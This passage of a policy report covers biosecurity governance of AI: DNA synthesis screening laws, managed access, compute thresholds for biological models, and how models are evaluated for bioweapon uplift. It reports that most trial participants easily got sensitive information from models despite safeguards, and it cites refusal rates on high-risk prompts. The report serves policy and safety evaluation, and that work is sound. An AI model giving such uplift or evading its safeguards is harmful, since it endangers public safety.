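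In January 2025, designers and biosecurity specialists met in Washington to turn the statement into practical steps. About 40 people attended in person, according to Rosetta Commons (2025). Their report, *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*, recommends making synthesis screening resilient to advances in AI, assessing the risks and benefits of design capabilities, and creating forums for continued discussion between scientists and policy specialists. It does not focus on triggers for models, although the capability assessments could supply evidence for them. CEPI, a vaccine funder that helped convene the meeting, reports in *Responsibly unleashing artificial intelligence in pandemic preparedness* that the statement has more than 250 signatories and supporters from over 30 countries.

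In *Protein design meets biosecurity*, Baker and Church (2024) proposed a further control on DNA synthesis, in which manufacturers' sequence and synthesis data would be stored in repositories that could be queried only in an emergency. These records might help investigators trace a dangerous molecule to its source, which no trigger on a model could do.

### Synthesis screening law in 2026

Edward You, who represented the FBI in the work on the US government's 2010 guidance for screening orders of synthetic nucleic acids, recalls in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that screening was initially voluntary and covered both customers and the sequences they ordered. In April 2024, the White House made buying from suppliers that follow its screening framework a condition of federal life sciences funding. A May 2025 executive order directed agencies to revise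 or replace that framework, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a notice from ASPR, the US health preparedness agency.

The replacement came on November 5, 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline, and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how it works. Anyone who receives federal life sciences money must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that print them, from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen orders with a system that NIST has verified, check who its customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who violates the policy can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years. The violation can also count against their whole institution.

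Those penalties apply only to recipients of federal funding. Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals have no duties under the policy, and a future administration could revise it. NIST's part also depends on funding, and 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that some scientists doubt the money will come.

Congress could extend screening to the whole market. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S.3741, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, in January 2026. It would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules for anyone who sells synthetic DNA, or equipment for making it, to people in the United States. Sellers would have to screen orders and verify customers, and would face audits and unannounced tests. A court could award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual and $750,000 against a company. Universities with a good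 record could get faster reviews. The department could exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks, and would have to review the rules at least every two years. The bill places no duties on AI model developers.

Mandatory screening of DNA synthesis orders has unusually wide support. In June 2026, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American DNA manufacturers in signing an open letter calling for it, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). AI companies have an obvious interest in a control that falls on somebody else, but the manufacturers were asking for rules on themselves, possibly because firms that screen carefully now compete against firms that avoid the cost. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) also backs the bill and notes that many leading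 US biotech firms already meet its standards.

Even so, neither S.3741 nor a similar House bill, H.R. 10197, had become law by mid-November. Both will lapse if they haven't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and NTI now hopes that the next Congress will pass a combined version early in its term. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in the UK, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that US rules could spread abroad because foreign suppliers want American customers. Wide coverage is still a goal, though, and Monrad and colleagues (2026) hope that more than 80% of suppliers will screen both orders and customers by 2030, as they write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, a plan from the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio.

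Anyone who would exempt models because screening will catch dangerous designs is relying on a control that US law does not yet require for every buyer. The case for the exemption would be stronger if Congress passed a bill like S.3741.

### What a trigger would cost

A practical argument also supports the protein designers' preference. A large AI company can hire people to handle a new legal duty, but a university group with a small budget may not be able to. Teran reports that US funding cuts have left some laboratories able to continue existing work but not start anything new. Such a group might decide not to build a model if doing so would trigger expensive legal duties.

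Academic developers also expect to share what they build. The 2024 statement makes openness the starting point for any decision about release and warns against using safety as an "unjustified excuse to limit open science". Some scientists think companies have used safety in this way.

The best-known dispute concerns AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules that bind to them. *Nature* published the study in 2024 without the model's code or weights. Critics objected that publishing this way gives a company publicity while weakening the rule that other scientists must be able to reproduce a result. After an open letter about the decision, a Google DeepMind employee announced that the company would release the weights within six months. Curtis and colleagues note that the announcement raised questions about why the company had withheld them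 in the first place. The company had earlier withheld the weights of AlphaMissense, which predicts the effects of mutations, to prevent "potentially unsafe applications", and some scientists doubted that safety was the only reason.

Curtis and colleagues also surveyed the Rosetta community. When developers had cited security as a reason to limit access to protein design tools, most respondents did not find it credible. But respondents disagreed widely on whether such limits are ever justified, and about half had come across at least one published article whose safety or security implications concerned them. The community seems to distrust the developers who cited security more than it rejects security as a reason to limit access.

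This distrust is an argument for a clear trigger rather than a vague one, which would give a company a better excuse for keeping a commercial product closed. If a regulator published the conditions for restricting a model, other scientists could check whether AlphaFold 3 or its successors met them instead of taking the developer's word.

### Managed access and who pays for it

Managed access falls between releasing a model openly and keeping it private. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* describes a managed access framework that Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello proposed in a January 2026 report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). The framework sorts biological AI tools into four risk levels, from very low to high, and sets checks on users according to the tool's level and the kind of access they want. The lowest level has no checks, while the highest requires users to document their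 project and work under their institution's oversight.

The kind of access matters because a developer who runs the model on a server and lets users send it requests, instead of releasing the weights, can monitor use and keep the built-in safeguards in place. Hosting the model can also widen access, since users don't need powerful computers of their own. The framework is not itself a trigger, but a law could make it one by requiring the checks for every tool at a given level.

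Carter and Butchello found that national laboratories, international collaborations and small organisations that had tried to manage access all struggled to find established resources for assessing risk or putting controls into practice. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* objects that promotion and tenure committees reward publications, open code and open weights. Its author, an academic at the University of Virginia who sits on such committees, says it took years to persuade them to value open software at all, and that most would not yet count a managed release as a comparable achievement. A laboratory that managed access would also have to pay to host and maintain the service for years, often long after the grant that funded the model had ended.

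NTI's *Risky Business* maintains that guardrails make innovation sustainable, but someone still has to pay for hosting. This is easier for companies. Teran notes that a growing number sell biological design services through web interfaces while keeping the underlying models private, and customers cover the cost. A university group would need either a funder to pay for the service or a shared host, such as the national laboratories Rivera suggested. Funders could also address the tenure problem by counting a well-run managed release as a research output when they judge applications.

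Extra conditions on access would raise costs further. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* recommends requiring biosafety certification for managed access to AI models with sufficiently high-risk biological capabilities. The aim is to prevent accidents as well as deliberate misuse, since screening DNA orders for malicious customers does not prevent accidents. Well-equipped institutes may already have the certification, but the small laboratories and new entrants that most worry GovAI probably do not, and they are the users least able to afford it.

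### Screening as one of the last barriers

Critics of a synthesis-only approach do not dispute that screening is useful, but they argue that it comes late. When an order reaches a DNA company, the customer already has the design, so screening is one of the last chances to stop misuse. The sponsors of S.3741 describe screening as a "stopgap" while the government develops a broader biosecurity strategy. 王 reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins considers screening necessary but only one tool among many, and that she also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

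Controls on models could add protection before screening. Suppose, for illustration, that screening stops 90% of dangerous attempts. With no other barrier, 10% would succeed. If controls on models had already stopped half of the attempts, only 5% would succeed. The gain would be smaller if people turned away from one model could simply download another, which is a serious problem while so many developers publish their weights. It would also be smaller if attempts that got past one barrier tended to get past the other.

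An earlier barrier need not cover every specialised model. Carter and Butchello would keep the vast majority of biological tools open, and their lowest risk level is effectively an exemption. It would apply to developers whose tools had been judged to pose very low risk, whereas the Commission's test exempts developers whose tools do only a few things.

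## Does training compute predict hazard in biological models?

A lower compute threshold for biological models makes sense only if regulators can learn something useful from a model's training compute. Arguments about this often mix up three questions: whether more compute makes a biological model more accurate, whether a more accurate model is more dangerous, and whether a threshold that only selects models for review needs to track danger at all. Someone could doubt that compute tracks danger and still support a compute threshold for reporting.

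### How much compute biological models use

In January 2024, biological models seemed likely to exceed the US order's threshold soon, because Epoch AI had estimated that their training compute was growing eight- to tenfold a year, about as fast as that of language models. The data were noisy, so Epoch AI dropped the smallest 20% to 40% of each year's training runs before fitting a trend.

Growth in training compute has since slowed. A newer analysis by Epoch AI separates protein language models, which generate sequences, from specialised models such as AlphaFold, which predict particular properties. It follows the four models with the most compute in each group. Compute has grown about 3.7-fold a year since May 2021 for the leading protein language models, and about 2.2-fold a year since May 2022 for the leading specialised models.

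Both rates are imprecise, with uncertainty ranges of 2.0 to 6.0 for protein language models and 1.1 to 7.4 for specialised models. When Epoch AI followed the top ten models instead of the top four, the estimates became 2.7 and 4.3 respectively, which reversed the order of the two groups. Only 163 of the 361 models in the dataset had compute estimates, but Epoch AI thinks it unlikely that it missed enough very large training runs to make growth falsely appear to slow, because such runs attract attention.

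Growth in the largest known runs has also slowed. If they had kept growing eightfold a year after xTrimoPGLM-100B in mid-2023, one would have passed 10^26 operations by early 2026, but the largest in Epoch AI's survey from that time used around 10^24. A fixed threshold therefore goes out of date more slowly than it seemed in 2024. A series of models that starts at a tenth of the threshold takes about 21 months to reach it at 3.7-fold annual growth, and almost three years at 2.2-fold.

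The table compares the training compute of five well-known models with the US order's biological threshold (10^23), the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk (10^25) and the general threshold in US rules (10^26). Rivera gives the figures for AlphaFold 3 and RFdiffusion. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, gives the figures for the other three.

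| Model | Main use | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of 10^23 | Share of 10^25 | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 (40 billion parameters) | Predicts effects of DNA changes, generates DNA | 2.25 × 10^24 | 22.5 | 22.5% | 2.3% |
| ESM3 (98 billion parameters) | Models and generates proteins | 1.07 × 10^24 | 10.7 | 10.7% | 1.1% |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Models and generates proteins | 6 × 10^23 | 6 | 6% | 0.6% |
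| AlphaFold 3 | Predicts structures | 1.38 × 10^23 | 1.4 | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| RFdiffusion | Generates new proteins | 2.14 × 10^20 | 0.002 | 0.002% | 0.0002% |

Even Evo 2 used less than a quarter of 10^25 operations. Regulators also need the developer's own count, because an estimate from published data can be too low. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (2024), the developers' preprint on ESM3, reports 771 billion unique tokens of training data. The usual formula then gives only 4.5 × 10^23 operations, less than half the reported total. The developers presumably ran through the data more than once, and the formula has to count a token every time the model trains on it.

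The last two rows list the models Rivera uses to criticize the order's threshold. The threshold covered the structure predictor but not RFdiffusion, which generates new proteins and could have more potential to create hazards. Rivera does not, however, think current design tools such as RFdiffusion need controlled access.

Two hand-picked models can't show how often this mismatch occurs, but fixing it by lowering the threshold would be hard. The threshold would have to fall almost 500-fold to cover RFdiffusion, to roughly the compute a single Nvidia A100 chip can deliver in eight days at full speed. That much compute would cost about $150 at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices. A graduate student could cross such a threshold unknowingly, and regulators would receive reports from a large part of the field.

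### Whether more compute makes a model more accurate

Heim and Koessler's case for compute thresholds starts from the tendency of more compute to lower a model's loss, or prediction error. That link seems to hold in biology. *A Comprehensive Review of Protein Language Models* (2025) reports that the loss of these models closely follows a power law, which for compute has the form:

loss ∝ compute^(−b)

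Each tenfold increase in compute then cuts the loss by the same proportion, which would be about 11% if b were 0.05. According to the review, protein models still look undertrained at a point where a language model would have had enough data, so further scaling could improve them substantially.

Developers of the largest models report gains in practical abilities too. The ESM3 preprint found that scaling to 98 billion parameters improved how the model represents proteins and generates new ones. After additional training to follow users' specifications, the larger versions also handled the hardest requests better than the smaller ones. EvolutionaryScale, the company that developed the model, presents this as a general rule in its *ESM3* announcement, saying that the benefits of scale seen elsewhere in AI "hold true in biology".

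Laboratory evidence is more persuasive than a company's own summary. In *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins*, Bhatnagar et al. (2025) tested proteins from ProGen3, a family of models with up to 46 billion parameters. The larger models generated viable proteins from a much wider range of protein families, and they improved more when trained further on laboratory measurements.

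Genomic models have improved as well. Brixi and colleagues gave Evo 2 the beginning of a small bacterial genome and had it generate the rest. Almost 70% of the genes it generated resembled known protein families, compared with 18% for the first Evo. Evo 2 took nearly 180 times as much compute to train, but its developers also changed its architecture and gave it more varied data, so the improvement can't be attributed to compute alone.

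However, larger models do not always do better on ProteinGym, a widely used set of benchmarks for protein models. Models must predict which changes to a protein's amino acids do the most damage, and their predictions are compared with 217 sets of experiments that measured the effects. When Rivera wrote, GEMME, which uses only a handful of easily understood parameters, ranked tenth of the 72 models with reported results, ahead of some much larger protein language models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes a later model with 111 million parameters that outperformed the previous leaders. It also reports that a genomic model with 200 million parameters beat one with 40 billion.

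Large models don't merely fail to improve at this task. Some get worse. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, describe the same decline in three families of models:

- ESM2 models with 650 million and 3 billion parameters beat the version with 15 billion
- the 3-billion-parameter xTrimoPGLM beat the versions with 10 billion and 100 billion
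- ProGen3 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters beat those with 10 billion and 46 billion

xTrimoPGLM-100B, the best-known model above the US threshold, was worse at predicting the effects of mutations than a model from the same family with 3% of its parameters.

Hou and colleagues also explain why. A protein language model estimates the probability of each amino acid at each position. To score a mutation, researchers compare the probability of the new amino acid with that of the original:

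score = log p(new) − log p(original)

A score near zero suggests a harmless change, and a strongly negative score suggests a damaging one. If a very weak model gives all 20 amino acids the same probability, every mutation scores zero. If a very large model gives the original amino acid a probability of 0.999 and divides the rest equally among the other 19, every mutation at that position scores about −9.9 (using natural logarithms). Neither model can separate the damaging changes from the harmless ones.

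Training rewards a model for assigning high probabilities to natural sequences, so larger models tend to assign them extremely high probabilities. On PTEN, a well-studied human protein, predictions from the ESM2 model with 150 million parameters had a correlation of 0.55 with measured effects on cell growth. The smallest and largest versions, with 8 million and 15 billion parameters, both scored below 0.3. Across 154 experiments, ESM2 models did best on proteins to which they assigned a moderate probability, around 0.3 per amino acid. Models of all sizes performed about equally well in that range.

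Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models ranked mutations better. This is compatible with the decline that Hou and colleagues found, which was clearest above 3 billion parameters, the largest size Maiwald and colleagues tested.

Other recent work mostly supports the finding that returns flatten for this task. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) found that in ESM2 models with 650 million parameters or more, the middle layers already performed well and the later ones added little. ProGen3 models improved more steadily from layer to layer.

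In a review of the field, arogozhnikov (2026) puts the plateau at around 1 billion parameters and the decline at around 5 billion. The best methods add information about a protein's three-dimensional structure or its evolutionary relatives rather than more parameters. The review mentions exceptions. In one family, a model with 6 billion parameters was better overall than one with 2 billion, and larger ProGen3 models usually did better after researchers trained them on laboratory results. The decline may therefore reflect how people train and use these models more than a permanent limit.

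Adding training sequences does not reliably improve protein models. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (2025) compared models trained on snapshots of a public protein database from 2011 to 2024. The researchers found no clear sign that later snapshots produced predictably better results, as would be expected if protein models scaled like language models. They interpret this as evidence that the field has not yet run out of useful data. Ali Madani of Profluent, the company behind ProGen3, told Fortune (2025) that the scaling laws his company had found depend mostly on training data, and that the supply is far from exhausted.

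These results leave open how much to trust ProteinGym as a measure of overall accuracy. In a blog post, Carlin praises the benchmark but objects to reporting one average across very different experiments. The average can also miss what a model is good at. Evo 2 ranks near the bottom of the leaderboard, according to arogozhnikov, but Brixi and colleagues report that it gets leading results on human DNA that doesn't code for proteins, which ProteinGym does not cover. Conclusions about scale also depend on the task a reader cares about, since scale seems to help a lot with generating varied proteins but soon stops helping with ranking mutations.

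Training compute is a better guide to risk for language models than for biological tools, partly because language models resemble each other more. Halstead expects a weaker relationship for biological tools because they are so varied. A structure predictor, a protein generator and a genomic model do different jobs, often with different architectures, so their FLOP totals are less useful for comparing their risks.

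Biological models also learn from a different kind of data than language models do. Arogozhnikov suggests that scaling worked for language models because their training text includes discussions, with examples, of almost any reasonable problem. A protein database contains sequences that evolution produced, but mostly not what each protein does or how well. A model can therefore become much better at predicting sequences without becoming better at the task a biologist has in mind.

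Epoch AI's survey concludes that compute "does not appear to be the primary bottleneck" for biological models, and that progress depends more on the availability and quality of data. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a summary of the National Academies' report, attributes the limits of current models largely to a lack of suitable training data. If this is right, a developer might gain more from an unusually good dataset and modest compute than from spending ten times as much on compute without better data.

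### Whether a more accurate model is more dangerous

A more accurate model could increase danger by reducing the laboratory work needed to find a design that works. If one design in a thousand works, a team would have to make and test about a thousand to find one. If a better model raised the rate to one in ten, the team would need only about ten tests. This is part of why Rivera expects design tools to matter more for security as they improve. But a team developing a medicine would benefit in the same way, so accuracy alone can't distinguish a dangerous model from a useful one.

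Hazard also depends on what a model predicts accurately. Evo 2 was trained with more compute than any other model in the table, but it does poorly on the human viruses left out of its training data. A model trained with the same compute on a different selection of genomes could have a similar average score but pose a very different risk.

How dangerous a model is depends on more than whether it has a relevant capability. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of biological AI published in September, assigns capabilities to risk tiers according to what a model can do, who can get access to it and how serious the consequences could be. It rates protein design as a moderate risk but would move it to another tier if the context changed. On this approach, a very accurate model available only to vetted researchers could rank below a less accurate one that anyone can download.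 The tiers are expert judgements, not measurements, so they can't show how strongly accuracy and danger are correlated.

Users can also improve a model's results after training by using more compute, which training thresholds don't count. Brixi and colleagues had Evo 2 propose many short pieces of DNA at each step, scored them with other models, and kept only the best. The designs matched the requested pattern predictably better as they generated more candidates. They describe this as the first such result for a biological language model. A regulator who knew Evo 2's training compute exactly would still not know how good its designs could be if someone used more compute to run it.

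Epoch AI suggests that compute may matter even less for capabilities related to misuse than for biological capabilities in general. The published evidence does not seem strong enough to support a firmer claim. Most of the studies above measure how well a model predicts or generates ordinary biological sequences, and inferring potential harm from those results relies on expert opinion.

### Whether a screening threshold has to predict danger

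Supporters of a compute threshold can accept much of this if they use the threshold only as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler suggest. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), compute is most useful as an "initial metric" because better data, training methods and architectures can raise capability without more compute. The paper also distinguishes thresholds above, at and below the scale of the leading models. A threshold below that scale is the most cautious choice but may burden developers unnecessarily.

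The US order's threshold of 10^23 has moved from one of these categories to another as biological models have grown. In 2023, it was close to the training compute of the largest models. By the time Evo 2 appeared, the largest models used more than 20 times that amount. A regulator who wants reports only from the few largest projects would now need a higher threshold, perhaps 10^24, which would cover Evo 2 and ESM3 but neither xTrimoPGLM-100B nor AlphaFold 3.

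A screen still has to do better than chance. Consider a hypothetical set of 1,000 biological models, of which 20 deserve serious concern, and a government with enough experts to review ten. If it chose ten at random, it would find 0.2 worrying models on average. Choosing the ten trained with the most compute would do no better if compute were unrelated to hazard. If those ten were ten times as likely as the average model to be worrying, the government would find two on average, far more than by chance, but would still miss the other 18.

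Large models may be worth examining for two reasons. ProGen3's results suggest that larger models can generate a wider range of working proteins, so developers are less likely to know in advance everything these models can do. Other researchers may also build on a large general model. In Epoch AI's survey, 253 of the 1,196 models were adaptations of existing ones, so one report about a popular base model could help officials understand dozens of later tools.

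However, the most popular base in the survey was the ESM-2 family, with 58 adaptations, and it was not among the three publicly known models above 10^23 that Halstead listed in 2024. A 10^23 threshold meant to cover influential models would therefore have missed the most influential family. The adaptations may also have needed very little extra compute. Halstead concludes that regulators who want to identify high-risk biological tools may need to go well beyond simple compute thresholds.

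Training compute may be a good enough screen for a reporting duty even if it predicts hazard only weakly. But officials may come to treat a model below the threshold as safe because nobody had to report it. This mistake is easier to make with biological models than with chatbots, since a small biological model can be the most capable in its field.

Regulators could test the compute threshold by reviewing all models above it and a random sample of those below. If worrying models were just as common in the sample, regulators could drop the compute criterion. Someone with access to the ratings in RAND's earlier index might be able to run a rough first test by comparing the training compute of the 13 tools rated high concern with that of the other 44.

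## How language models and biological models are tested for danger

Regulators need a separate way to tell which models are dangerous before they can check whether a compute threshold catches the right ones. Testers of language models usually compare a model's answers with experts' answers, or give the model to people and measure whether it improves their performance. Assessors of biological AI models mostly read what developers have published and judge what each tool could do. A single capability standard would have to draw on both kinds of evidence, which differ in what they measure and in how strong a conclusion they support.

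### Question sets

A 2024 RAND red-team study, in which people played attackers, found that the language models of the time did not measurably change the risk of a biological attack. Later models needed their own tests, but few developers ran them with people. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reported in July that only one of seven developers, Anthropic, had published a trial comparing people who used its model with people who had only the internet. The groups had eight to ten members, who spent up to two days writing a plan for outside graders to score. In groups that small, one very skilled participant can noticeably shift the average.

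Question sets are much easier to repeat. The best known for biological risk is the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. According to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, each question presents a laboratory problem, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The test covers knowledge that matters for competent laboratory work and is hard to find on the web. The major AI companies share it through the Frontier Model Forum, so it is the closest thing language model developers have to a common measure.

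Raw scores look low because the format is strict. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model has to identify all the correct statements in a list of four to ten. With four statements, a random guess would be right about one time in 16. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not consult colleagues, which is not how most of them work. They scored 22.1% on average. Anthropic reports that its Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58%.

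METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Until then, companies could cite scores below the expert level to help rule out danger. A high score does not prove that a model is dangerous, because laboratory work involves more than answering questions about it, but it is a good reason to test further and perhaps to add safeguards in the meantime.

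Small differences in score mean little. Anthropic recently updated the software that runs the test. Claude Opus 5 scored 59% and Claude Mythos 5 scored 56% on the old version, while Mythos 5 scored 59% and Opus 5 scored 55% on the new one. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, but a law with a trigger at 57% would have applied to a different model depending on which version the developer ran.

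Refusals cause a bigger problem. On two related question sets, SecureBio found that two models refused between 35% and 90% of the questions but scored higher than a newer OpenAI model on those they answered. A model that refuses 60% of the questions and gets 70% of the rest right scores 28% if refusals count as wrong answers and 70% if the tester leaves them out. Neither score fairly measures the model's ability, since it probably refuses the questions that sound most dangerous. Developers can avoid much of this problem by testing a version without safeguards, although Anthropic found that even its version occasionally refused.

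### Two trials with novices

Question sets test a model alone, but the concern is what a person could do with its help. Researchers have therefore run controlled trials in which some novices can use language models and others have only the internet. The difference between the groups' results directly measures uplift, which is how much the models help.

Language models gave novices a large uplift on computer-based tasks. Zhang and colleagues gave novices problems from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to several leading models of 2025 were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with an uncertainty range of 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards.

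The study had only 57 participants. Ten people without a science background answered all the multiple-choice and short written questions, alternating between working with and without the models. The other 47 had scientific training and programming experience, and typically completed one long task each. Some participants had worked on testing language models before, which may have made them better than an ordinary novice at getting useful answers. Even so, the models often did better alone than novices did with their help.

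The largest laboratory trial produced a much weaker result. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and leading language models with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked on five tasks in a laboratory without human guidance. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used a model.

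The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Few people had expected this. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Hong and colleagues report that forecasters expected completion rates of 27% with models and 12% without. According to METR, several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat because of the result.

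The models may still have helped. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that models raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models could therefore have made novices somewhat less successful or more than doubled their success. The upper end of the range suggests that a gain as large as the one on computer tasks was unlikely for laboratory tasks in mid-2025.

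People with models also made more partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the model group succeeded. On one task, people with models succeeded about six days sooner. A regulator who looked only at completion rates would miss these differences, although someone who gets further without finishing a task has not yet produced anything.

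### How a high score and a weak laboratory result can both be true

Small error rates compound over a long process. Suppose the process involves ten decisions, and a model has a 90% chance of giving the right advice on each. A novice who follows all the advice will get every decision right only about 35% of the time (0.9^10). An expert who notices and corrects half the model's mistakes will do so about 60% of the time (0.95^10). The model would have the same high test score in both cases. Hong and colleagues suggest something similar, since novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next.

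A later look at the participants' conversations supports this explanation. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined one task for SecureBio and RAND. The task began with planning decisions that participants could make entirely on a computer, where a language model ought to be most useful. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks and found that only 29 people had used a plan that could have worked. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as getting the first planning decision right and only 12 as completing the task, which made most of the difficulty seem to lie in the hands-on work.

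Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 succeeded, or 41%. If all 56 had had a workable plan, the same 12 successes would be a rate of 21%. So bad advice probably explains part of the weak result that people had attributed to a lack of practical skill. The size of this effect is hard to estimate, because those who planned correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues add that models released in 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and they expect that a new trial could find greater uplift.

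Some practical knowledge is also hard to convey in text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Others at SecureBio think people overrate this barrier. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warn biosecurity professionals against relying on inexperience to stop misuse. The trial offers some support for their view, because more than half of the internet-only group succeeded at one task researchers had expected to be difficult without a mentor.

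Participants may also have used the models less effectively than they could have. They had four hours of training in using them, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image. METR therefore warns that such trials could underestimate what people will be able to do once they are used to the models or have better software built around them. However, heavier use did not predict success on the one task where Hong and colleagues could check, so more practice with a chatbot would not necessarily have helped.

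A weak trial result is therefore a poor basis for a lasting exemption. Four new leading models appeared while the trial was running, and the next generation may give better advice. METR proposes running trials perhaps twice a year to check whether the question sets that developers use for each release still reflect how much models really help. Finding people to run the trial was harder than paying for it, since the work took a team of four more than a year. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than METR's figure for one well-known biology question set.

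METR's proposal assumes that a developer can tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial turns out badly. This is usually possible for a chatbot on a company's servers, but not for models with open weights, which include many biological models. Developers of open-weight models would need the result before release. A trial at this price would cost about 27 times as much as training a model to the biological threshold in the 2023 US order, based on Heim and Koessler's prices.

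### Developers' own assessments

AI companies combine these methods with expert opinion to decide whether a model has crossed one of their thresholds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, placed the models below the company's threshold for novel weapons but called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, and its account of that decision shows how much such judgements depend on a few people's opinions.

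Anthropic asked experts to rate the model's help on a scale from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading specialist. The biologists' median rating was 2, which indicates that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Nobody gave it a 4. Two chemists gave it a 3, for help comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a third gave it a 0. With a panel this small, choosing a different chemist could change the result considerably.

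In another exercise, five teams had 16 hours to solve a defensive problem with the model's help. Two teams had relevant specialists and three had only general biologists. Independent graders could not reliably tell the specialist teams from the generalist teams, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This is evidence that a model can narrow a gap in expertise. However, every team had the model, so the exercise could not measure how much it helped. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model, but a comparison with teams that didn't have it would have been more convincing.

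On the automated tests, Mythos 5.1 passed most of the thresholds that Anthropic considers notable. The company still decided that the model could not replace scarce specialists, because reviewers found that it rarely had original ideas, planned too optimistically and made mistakes that took expertise to catch. Anthropic calls its automated tests "necessary but not sufficient" for the decision. It plans to retire one of them because the automatic grading can pass designs that would not work and reject approaches that might.

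This seems a reasonable way to weigh the evidence, and Anthropic has been open about the weak points. But it is hard for anyone else to repeat. Another company could get the same test scores, consult a panel that rates the model's abilities more highly, and reach the opposite conclusion.

As with Claude Opus 4, Anthropic has added safeguards to its newer models without waiting for certainty. It treats Mythos 5.1 as meeting its lower threshold, which covers help to people with basic training, although it finds it hard to say with full confidence that the model does. In a post about Fable 5's biology safeguards, Anthropic said more directly that the model could give a malicious user significant uplift. METR likewise advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, since good ones take months to develop.

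Some published tests measure a model's safeguards. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the OpenAI model refused 66% of high-risk prompts and responded properly to 99% of safe ones. The best models refuse more than 90% of high-risk prompts. These figures are useful for deciding whether a company should improve its filters before release, but they can't show whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. A model that refuses every dangerous request could still be capable of fulfilling them, which would matter if someone stole its weights.

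### Judging biological models on paper

These methods are hard to apply to biological models. When testers red-team a chatbot, an expert can read its advice and judge it, but a protein model produces a string of amino acids, and often only a laboratory can establish whether the protein would do what the designer intended. The most direct way to test whether a model can design something dangerous would be to make what it designs, and routine safety tests should not involve that.

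A trial with novices would not help much either, because most of them cannot use the tools. The relevant trial would compare teams of experts with and without a model. METR expects such trials to be substantially harder, since experts are difficult to recruit and success in original research is difficult to define. It wants researchers to start piloting them now. Researchers could use a harmless design problem and count how many laboratory tests each team needs to find a working design, but someone would have to judge how well the result applies to a dangerous problem.

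For now, the most systematic evidence is the index that RAND developed with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, known as the Global Risk Index. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, explains that the assessors found 1,131 tools in eight categories and narrowed them to 57 at the frontier. They then gave each of the 57 a composite score. As Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, summarise it, the index has three criteria:

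- misuse-relevant capability, or what the tool can do that might help someone cause harm
- maturity, or how far the tool has developed towards practical use
- availability, or how easily other people can get it

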